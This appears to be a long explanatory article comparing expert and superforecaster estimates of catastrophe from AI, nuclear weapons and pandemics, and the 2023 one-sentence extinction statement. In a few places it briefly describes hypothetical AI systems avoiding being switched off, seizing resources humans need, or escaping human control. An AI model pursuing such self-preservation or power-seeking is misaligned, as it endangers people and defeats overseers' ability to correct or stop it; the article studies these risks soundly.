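The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of the whole panel had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to an idea Ord relied on, that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

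Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the correlation does not show that learning the arguments makes people worried. Some respondents may also not have studied the subject because they thought it too speculative. The panel was small, with about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field had also attended. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers' average agreement that others overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

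### Panels of people who are already concerned

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked the people due to attend for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the AI Impacts surveys.

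People usually devote their careers to preventing a disaster because they think it is fairly likely, so a high median from this group is unsurprising. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already took these risks seriously. One critic added that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a particular set of ideas, and had then circulated essays promoting some of those ideas. An organiser accepted the first point for this kind of event, but thought many guests had probably answered before reading the essays.

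The question did not mention AI, so the 25% should include nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause. Respondents also understood disempowerment in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. The organisers also asked where the field should direct more effort, and 73% chose the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example by establishing a permanent authoritarian state.

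*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a talk on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was in the 40–60% range, about ten times as high as in the 2023 survey. The difference is probably mainly due to the audience having chosen to come, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and more than two years had passed.

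Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned a broader panel of 272 AI experts from industry, academia, government and the wider community (University of Queensland, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts judged AI to be a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector.

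MIT's Sloan business school reports that the experts put catastrophic risks from AI far above standard tolerability thresholds, which are limits on how much risk a society or an industry will accept. These limits are usually very low for disasters that could kill many people, so a risk can be far above them and still be unlikely. The dangers the school describes include hacking, biological weapons and the concentration of power. Many events of these kinds would harm large numbers of people without killing anywhere near a tenth of humanity, so the results cannot be used as an estimate of the probability of global catastrophe.

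Another survey of AI researchers made the news in November 2026. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% had chosen faster progress. The difference suggests growing unease, but AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an answer, and it asked what would make respondents optimistic, not what they would support. A preference for slower development also doesn't show how likely respondents think disaster is, since a researcher might want a slowdown because of a 50% chance of extinction, a 1% chance, or the loss of jobs.

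## Forecasters and specialists on the same dangers, 2022 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Unlike most surveys of AI researchers, it covered AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and used the same death thresholds for each. Superforecasters and domain experts debated one another for months before giving their final forecasts.

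### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute found the superforecasters through Good Judgment, a forecasting company. It recruited the experts by advertising and approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

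Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the superforecasters and experts shared their reasoning and tried to persuade each other, and teams wrote up their main arguments. In the fourth stage, everyone gave a final forecast.

The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to judge accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. This gives people a reason to work hard on questions that will not be resolved in their lifetimes. But it tests how well they know other people's opinions, which may have little to do with how well they predict the future.

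### The odds for 2100

The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and Hadshar. The bottom row comes from the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and Hadshar. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 remain alive.

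| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% (experts in all fields) | 1% | 6% (experts in all fields) |

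Only the superforecasters' columns show one group's ranking. In the other columns, each figure comes from specialists in that danger (about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and seven for disease). The experts' total of 20% comes from a wider group than the AI specialists' 12%, so dividing 12% by 20% would not give AI's share of the risk.

The superforecasters' figures for each cause of catastrophe, including 0.05% for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, add up to about 8%, close to the 9.05% they gave for catastrophe from any cause. Their figures for extinction add up to less than 0.5%, although they put the total at 1%. They may have had other causes in mind, but these figures are medians, which need not add up to the total even when each person's answers do.

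These medians are still in use, since The Lancet Commission drew on the 2022 odds for its ranking of October 2026.

### Nuclear weapons first, then AI

The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first as a cause of catastrophe, at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. For extinction, they ranked AI first, at 0.38%, about five times their figure for nuclear weapons.

Dividing the superforecasters' medians for extinction by their medians for catastrophe gives a rough idea of why. The results imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The nuclear ratio is close to the one in 50 implied by combining Ord's estimate with the 2015 odds. The AI ratio is far lower than in the 2008 Oxford survey, where the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were equal.

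Several teams argued, as Ord had, that a nuclear war would probably spare some people, since nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. Participants disagreed mainly about nuclear winter. Some thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Nobody has tested the climate models that predict nuclear winter, and some forecasters suspected that researchers who campaign for disarmament had chosen alarming assumptions.

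Teams made a similar argument about AI, saying that millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. But some participants said a system might kill these people without hunting them, by using up resources they need or by changing the climate to suit machines until humans could not survive in it. A nuclear war could reach everyone in a comparable way only through nuclear winter.

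AI ranks first for both outcomes in the AI specialists' figures. Among the specialists, nuclear weapons rank above disease for catastrophe, at 8% against 3.85% for the two kinds of pathogen together, but below it for extinction, at 0.55% against about 1%. Williams writes that every group considered disease the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which does not fit these medians. There were only seven disease specialists, so one or two different answers could have changed the order.

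The superforecasters' ranking by probability also differed from their priorities for new money. In Hadshar's comparison of how participants would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. In a later survey, participants divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had spent anything on these dangers. The superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. They seem to have thought that a nuclear catastrophe was more likely but that AI was neglected.

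### The ranking by 2030, 2050 and 2100

The tournament also shows how much the horizon matters. These are the medians for global catastrophe by the end of three different years:

| Danger and group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear specialists | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

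Both groups rank nuclear weapons first for 2030, but the specialists rank AI first for 2050. Superforecasters consider a nuclear catastrophe 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) converted the nuclear odds into yearly rates. The superforecasters' rate is between 0.05% and 0.06% at all three dates, and the nuclear specialists' rate is about 0.11%. Both groups therefore treated nuclear war as a state risk, with much the same danger every year. The superforecasters' odds for AI work out at roughly 0.001% a year up to 2030 and 0.04% a year from then until 2050, which is closer to the pattern of a step risk.

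### Why few people changed their minds

The forecasters and specialists had access to the same arguments and could earn money by persuading each other. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had changed the other's views much. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

Some of the reasons were practical. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described written discussions in which replies could take more than a week, notes were written hastily, and teams consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. According to the same comments, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. The experts who stayed may have differed from those who left, and the experts' medians partly reflect who had the patience to finish.

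About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could explain some of the experts' higher estimates of the danger from AI, but taking part in the movement doesn't show that a person's reasons are bad.

The teams disagreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century and what it would do if it did. A survey after the tournament helps separate these disagreements. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that could fully replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%.

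The specialists' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times as high with it. So disagreement about the arrival date explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it must come from differing views about what happens afterwards, such as whether AI systems would seek power and whether people could stop them. The comparison is rough because the conditional question covered extinction from any cause.

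The Forecasting Research Institute later brought 22 people together to work on this disagreement. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general.

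### People who fear everything more

The institute found that participants who gave higher odds for AI also tended to give higher odds for disease and nuclear weapons. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from a general tendency to expect disasters, or from different habits in estimating small probabilities.

This tendency would affect the size of the odds more than their order, since someone who triples every estimate still ranks the dangers the same way. The tendency also cannot explain the whole difference between the groups, which varied by danger. The nuclear specialists' median for catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', while the AI specialists' was nearly six times as high. For extinction from an engineered pathogen, the specialists' median was a hundred times the superforecasters', although the gap in percentage points was smaller than for AI.

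People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower odds of disaster. Among the fifth of AI specialists who scored best at this, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe was 3%, compared with 12% for all AI specialists, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' higher scores came mainly from predicting other superforecasters. Many of them had spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have known each other's views better without knowing more about AI.

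The smallest odds deserve particular caution. The extreme wording effect among college graduates, mentioned in the previous section, came from a survey that the institute ran alongside the tournament. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters had more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could change a figure as small as 0.074%.

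### The first answers

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They covered subjects such as AI tests, renewable energy, nuclear arsenals and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were far more accurate than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions.

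Both groups underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than expected on three standard tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and in July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a 9.7% chance and domain experts 24.6%.

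The experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated many times over how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts again missed by more. The experts may have expected technology of all kinds to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

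Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, and simple methods do well on those. The comparison is a poor test of forecasts about dangers such as loss of control of AI, because a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will be right every time until the first catastrophe.

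Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which supports using panels instead of single experts. But individuals could err in different directions on these questions. If almost everyone underestimates AI, as happened here, the median will too.

The institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how worried they were about risks up to 2100. The results therefore give no good reason to prefer the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate for an AI catastrophe to the specialists' 12%.

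If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, the result would hardly favour either group, because the superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.99% chance and the AI specialists gave it 99.65%. Questions about AI progress are more useful for comparing the groups because their answers were very different. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave it 9%.

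Faster progress still matters to the odds for 2100, because doubt about whether advanced AI would arrive was one reason to give a low figure. Judging by the conditional forecasts, a typical superforecaster who became certain that it would arrive by 2070 might raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from about 0.2% to about 1%. That would still be below the 2% that the AI specialists gave without assuming it would arrive by then.

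### A larger group of nuclear specialists

Thirteen nuclear specialists is a small sample, but in 2024 the institute published a survey of 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters. Participants typically spent nine hours on it. Williams and colleagues asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters, while a sample of the American public gave 10%.

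At the yearly rate implied by superforecasters' 2022 forecasts, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over 20 years would be about 1.3%. For a similar period, the 2024 superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of a nuclear disaster with a threshold of ten million deaths. Their figure should be the higher of the two, because ten million deaths is far below the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, and any such catastrophe would also count as a disaster under the 2024 definition.

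The two groups had different members and answered different questions on different dates, so this does not show that superforecasters became less worried about nuclear war. But it does raise doubts about how firmly they ranked nuclear weapons above AI in 2022. If they had put the odds of a nuclear catastrophe at 1%, a quarter of their actual estimate, AI would have ranked first for catastrophe as well as extinction.

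The specialists' answers are more consistent with each other. Thirteen of them had put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 3.4% by 2050, or about 2.4% over 20 years. The larger group put the chance of a nuclear war that kills ten million people at 5%. Both figures could be right if about half of such wars went on to kill a tenth of humanity. That seems a high proportion, since the second death toll is 80 times the first, but a severe nuclear winter could produce it.

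In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 79 specialists in arms control and security gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but this is only slight evidence that they overestimated the danger, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five.

The specialists in the 2024 survey thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a nuclear disaster, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over that rivalry and four others: China and the United States, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and the two Koreas. Their median estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 was 25%, and they thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear disaster.

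Doubling the 5% median gives about a 10% chance of a nuclear disaster if China invades. With a 25% chance of an invasion, that scenario would account for 2.5 percentage points, or half of the total risk. These numbers are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

The participants thought that six policies together could halve the nuclear risk. One was a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis. Another would have every nuclear-armed state review how its weapons might go off or be launched by mistake. The median specialist gave each of these two a 15% chance of adoption.

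### Disease and AI

The 2022 odds for disease are the least reliable in the tournament. The organisers worried that detailed discussion of deadly pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so they kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from disease out of the main tournament. Participants answered them privately in surveys before and after it and did not have to explain their answers, so they could not test each other's reasoning the way they could on AI and nuclear weapons.

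The specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. They gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050. The superforecasters expected slightly more such attacks but gave much lower odds of extinction. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their views across questions, or that the specialists were thinking of routes the questions missed, such as a pathogen released by an AI system. Some specialists may also have placed most of the danger after 2050.

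For natural disease, participants could start from the record of past epidemics. Several teams estimated that this record would imply a 20–24% chance that, by 2100, an epidemic would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, and the specialists' was 8.14%. Both groups reduced the historical rate considerably, mainly because of modern medicine and vaccines. There is no such record for pathogens designed with the help of AI, which is one reason the two groups differed much more on engineered disease.

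In 2025 the institute published a separate study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, on the biological dangers of large language models and the measures that might limit them.

### The panel of 2026

The institute's newer project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), collects monthly forecasts from a panel of 339 AI experts in industry, academia and policy. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel was asked about global catastrophes, defined by the same threshold as in 2022. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their odds with no scenario stated.

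| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, no scenario stated | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 five times as likely, and one by 2030 more than 12 times as likely. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress would leave governments and societies less time to adapt.

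The scenarios describe the world in 2030, but the forecasts run to 2100, so the 2% for slow progress includes the danger from any later breakthrough. Worlds with rapid and slow progress might also differ in other ways, such as how fiercely states compete. For both reasons, the fivefold difference is not quite a measure of how much danger a government could remove by slowing AI down.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) argued that even the slowest scenario in the panel's earlier report described AI close to or at human level by 2030. If respondents read the Wave 9 scenario in the same way, the 2% would be too high for a world in which AI progress really stalled.

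The same critic also pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had reported respondents' answers as the probability of each scenario, when respondents had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for events. The institute later corrected this, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show. A reader cannot combine the 2% and the 10% into one estimate from these forecasts, because that requires the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

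Estimates were far higher for disasters much smaller than one that kills 800 million people. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. In 2022 superforecasters had been much less worried than specialists about AI catastrophes, so their higher figure here suggests that they do not dismiss the dangers of AI in general. They expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure to be the most likely causes.

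### AI's share of the total risk

The panel also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for an AI catastrophe. The institute divided each expert's figure for AI by their figure for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

Dividing 10% by 15% also gives 67%, but the two methods can produce very different answers. The person with the median estimate for AI is usually not the person with the median estimate for all causes, so the ratio of the medians may not match anybody's opinion. Here are two invented panels of three people with the same medians as the real one:

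| Panellist | First panel: AI | First panel: any cause | First panel: share | Second panel: AI | Second panel: any cause | Second panel: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 83% | 4% | 15% | 27% |
| 3 | 14% | 15% | 93% | 12% | 13% | 92% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 83% | 10% | 15% | 27% |

Both panels have median estimates of 10% for AI and 15% for all causes. But two of the three people on the first panel attribute most of the danger to AI, while two of the three on the second attribute about a quarter of it to AI. Dividing the medians gives an AI share of 67% for both panels, which hides this difference. For the same reason, dividing the 2% for AI with slow progress by 30% does not show that the panel put the total risk at 6.7%.

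A share of 67% suggests that, with rapid progress, at least half of the experts considered AI a greater danger than everything else combined. With slow progress, a typical expert attributed most of the risk to other causes. That expert might still have ranked AI first if nuclear war, disease and the other dangers each had less than 30%. The published results do not include separate odds for those dangers, so the ninth wave does not directly update the 2022 ranking of AI against nuclear weapons.

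The shares also depend on how people classify disasters that fit more than one category. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were substantial in themselves. If the first group counted every disaster involving AI as an AI disaster, the 67% includes some of the risk that other rankings list under nuclear war or disease.

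### How far 2022 and 2026 can be compared

At first glance, the table suggests that AI specialists became less worried. In 2022 they gave an AI catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, and in 2026 the expert panel gave it 10%, even assuming rapid progress. The estimate for 2050 fell from 5% to 2%, with no scenario assumed. Such a decline would be surprising, because AI advanced faster over those four years than most of the 2022 participants had expected.

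The change of panel is a more likely explanation for the difference than experts changing their minds. The 2022 group consisted of about 30 AI specialists who had signed up for a four-month tournament on extinction risk and stayed until the end. The 2026 panel is much larger and forecasts many aspects of AI, from electricity use to robotics. People who volunteer to discuss extinction for months are probably more worried about it than the average AI expert, as the guests at the Summit on Existential Security were.

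The forecast risk by 2030 was 0.35% in 2022 and 0.3% in 2026, but the first figure covered about eight years and the second about four and a half, so the yearly risk rose by roughly half. The yearly risk through 2050 fell by about half. The 2026 panel, which had also revised its forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, saw relatively more of the danger in the next few years and less later.

The published Wave 9 results don't include superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe, so there is no figure to compare with their 2.13% in 2022. The available figures for AI's share of the risk, 24% in 2022 and 30% in 2026, are close but not comparable. The 2022 figure is superforecasters' median for AI divided by their median for any cause, with no scenario assumed, while the 2026 figure is the median of individual experts' shares under a scenario of slow progress.

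The Forecasting Research Institute now also repeats its questions weekly, with AI systems as the forecasters. *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects several leading models' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, both overall and from AI. Frequent repetition makes it easier to keep the wording fixed, but the panel will change whenever a new model replaces an old one. The models come close to superforecasters' accuracy on short-run questions, but in the 2022 tournament people's accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to their views about 2100.

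## The 2023 statement that named AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known public comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. The statement is one sentence long and contains no forecast. Its signatories call for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale" risks.

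Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had made blunter comparisons. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In August 2017, during a crisis over North Korea's missile tests, he wrote that AI posed vastly more risk than North Korea.

### Why it was one sentence

In February 2026, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that he had initiated the statement. He said that extinction from AI had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it (*Evidence*, 2026). A few weeks before the statement appeared, Krueger had asked in a New Scientist comment piece, *Facing AI extinction* (2023), why more experts weren't speaking up.

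The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a similar reason for publishing it. The organisers wanted to make severe AI risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. An opinion is common knowledge when the people who hold it know that others do too, which makes it less risky to express.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the sentence has just 22 words so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers or the remedies could all sign it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He thought a list of 30 possible policies would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it then spread to the main AI companies, where some employees signed.

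Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models, but few of the signatories worked at the leading companies. The May statement was probably easier for those companies' leaders to sign because it did not commit them to any specific action, whereas the pause would have required them to stop some of their work.

More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, and TIME later reported more than 500. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

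A few signatories specialised in the older dangers. Angela Kane had been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore directed a centre on strategic weapons. Their signatures give the comparison with nuclear war some credibility, though neither was an expert on AI.

A list of signatures can't show what experts in general believe, because nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined to sign it. The AI Impacts survey five months later gives no evidence that the statement made the field as a whole more worried.

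### What the signatories agreed to

The signatories agreed that the world should treat extinction from AI as the same class of problem as pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not agree on how likely it was, or when or how it might happen. One signatory could think the main danger was terrorists using AI, while another could think it was loss of control.

The sentence also compares different levels of harm. It mentions extinction only for AI and describes pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale" risks, so someone could sign it while believing that no pandemic or nuclear war would kill everyone.

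People can give two dangers equal priority without thinking them equally likely. In 2022, superforecasters estimated a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction. If the nuclear catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the expected loss would be 0.4% of all people, compared with 0.38% for extinction by AI. A forecaster who accepted those figures could sign the statement while believing that a nuclear catastrophe was about ten times as likely as extinction by AI.

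Priority also depends on what more effort could achieve. Someone might put AI in the same class as nuclear war because few people work on AI safety, even if they thought nuclear war would do more damage. People could sign the statement for any of these reasons, which helped it attract signatures but makes it nearly useless as evidence of how signatories ranked AI against the other risks.

The statement is also compatible with a good deal of scepticism. In Field's survey, 43% of the experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Since 77% wanted technical researchers to be concerned about such risks, at least 20% must have held both views. Someone with both views could sign the statement and still object to most of the headlines about it.

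### From a shared priority to an equal risk

The signatories had not ranked the risk from AI as equal to that from pandemics or nuclear war, but the organisers were among the first to present the statement that way. In the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety said that scientists were warning of a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". The same day, Roose described the danger as "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, and Fortune (2023) used almost the same words.

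Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, made a similar change a week later. In an interview quoted in LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), he said that AI's creators had talked about risks "on a scale on parallel with nuclear war and pandemics". He was more careful at London Tech Week, where he spoke of risks that "some would call existential" and that others would put alongside pandemics or nuclear war, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

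In his October speech, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the statement accurately but added caveats. He placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) nevertheless presented the claim of equal risk as Sunak's own warning.

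People later attached probabilities to the statement, which contained none. In 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Canadian committee that researchers and company heads had signed because superintelligence would escape human control. He immediately added that many of the people building AI put the risk at 10% to 20%, so a listener could easily think that everyone who signed had endorsed those odds.

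### Quotations and decisions

Political leaders quoted the statement within months, but it is much harder to show that it changed any of their decisions. Some of the British policies associated with it predate it. On 24 May 2023, six days before publication, Sunak discussed risks up to "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). His government had already set up an AI taskforce with an initial £100 million. All three executives signed the statement, so it and the government's interest in extreme risks came partly from the same people.

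Sunak reposted the statement when it came out and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. His October speech is the best evidence of an effect on policy. He quoted the statement and said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks. He then announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

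The statement was therefore part of his public case for the institute. That doesn't prove it caused the decision, since he also cited intelligence assessments of how criminals and terrorists could use AI. The institute was to study harms ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, a much broader task than preventing extinction.

A week later, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration does not mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war. The signatories were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, so the declaration partly treats AI as something that amplifies other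 risks.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that, besides its declaration, the summit had led to an international scientific report chaired by Bengio, an agreement between some governments and companies to test models before release, and plans for further summits in South Korea and France. Bengio had signed the statement, but he was also one of the world's leading AI researchers and might well have been chosen anyway. The report followed the example of the international panel on climate change rather than any institution for nuclear weapons.

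Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence to the European Parliament in September 2023. In the speech, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), she urged members to adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. She also called for a global panel of experts on AI's risks and benefits. Her one new initiative on AI would give start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers to train their models. None of these proposals depended on AI being as dangerous as nuclear war, and cheaper access to computing power would help companies develop AI faster.

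US congressional attention also began before the statement. Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), and Senator Josh Hawley asked at the hearing whether AI would turn out like the atom bomb, a breakthrough with terrible consequences.

The subcommittee met again on 25 July for a hearing subtitled "Principles for Regulation" (US Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). All three witnesses, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had signed the statement. According to ThePrint, Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened by saying that the experts building AI were "warning of human extinction" and that he wanted to use the hearing to write laws. Amodei concentrated on the nearer danger that AI could soon help many more people carry out biological attacks.

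Blumenthal's words show that the warning had reached Congress, but a hearing does not by itself change the law. Attention also faded in some places. In 2026, Common Dreams quoted Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, complaining that the Senate committee responsible for technology policy had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

### How far the likeness goes

To give AI the same class of priority as pandemics and nuclear war, the signatories only had to believe that all three could do enough harm to justify a worldwide effort. Hendrycks went further in the press release, saying that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". Whether the same methods would work for AI depends on more specific similarities between the dangers.

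Hendrycks compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. The comparison is fair in one respect, since people can foresee a weapon before it exists. It is weaker on mechanism, because by early 1939 physicists could calculate the energy released when a uranium nucleus split, and nobody can make a similar calculation for loss of control of AI. Krueger told the Canadian committee that a small error in a superintelligent system's goals might lead it to take resources that people need to survive, but experts disagree about whether such a system would behave that way. Malicious use is easier to compare with a pandemic, because a virus designed with AI would spread and kill like any other virus.

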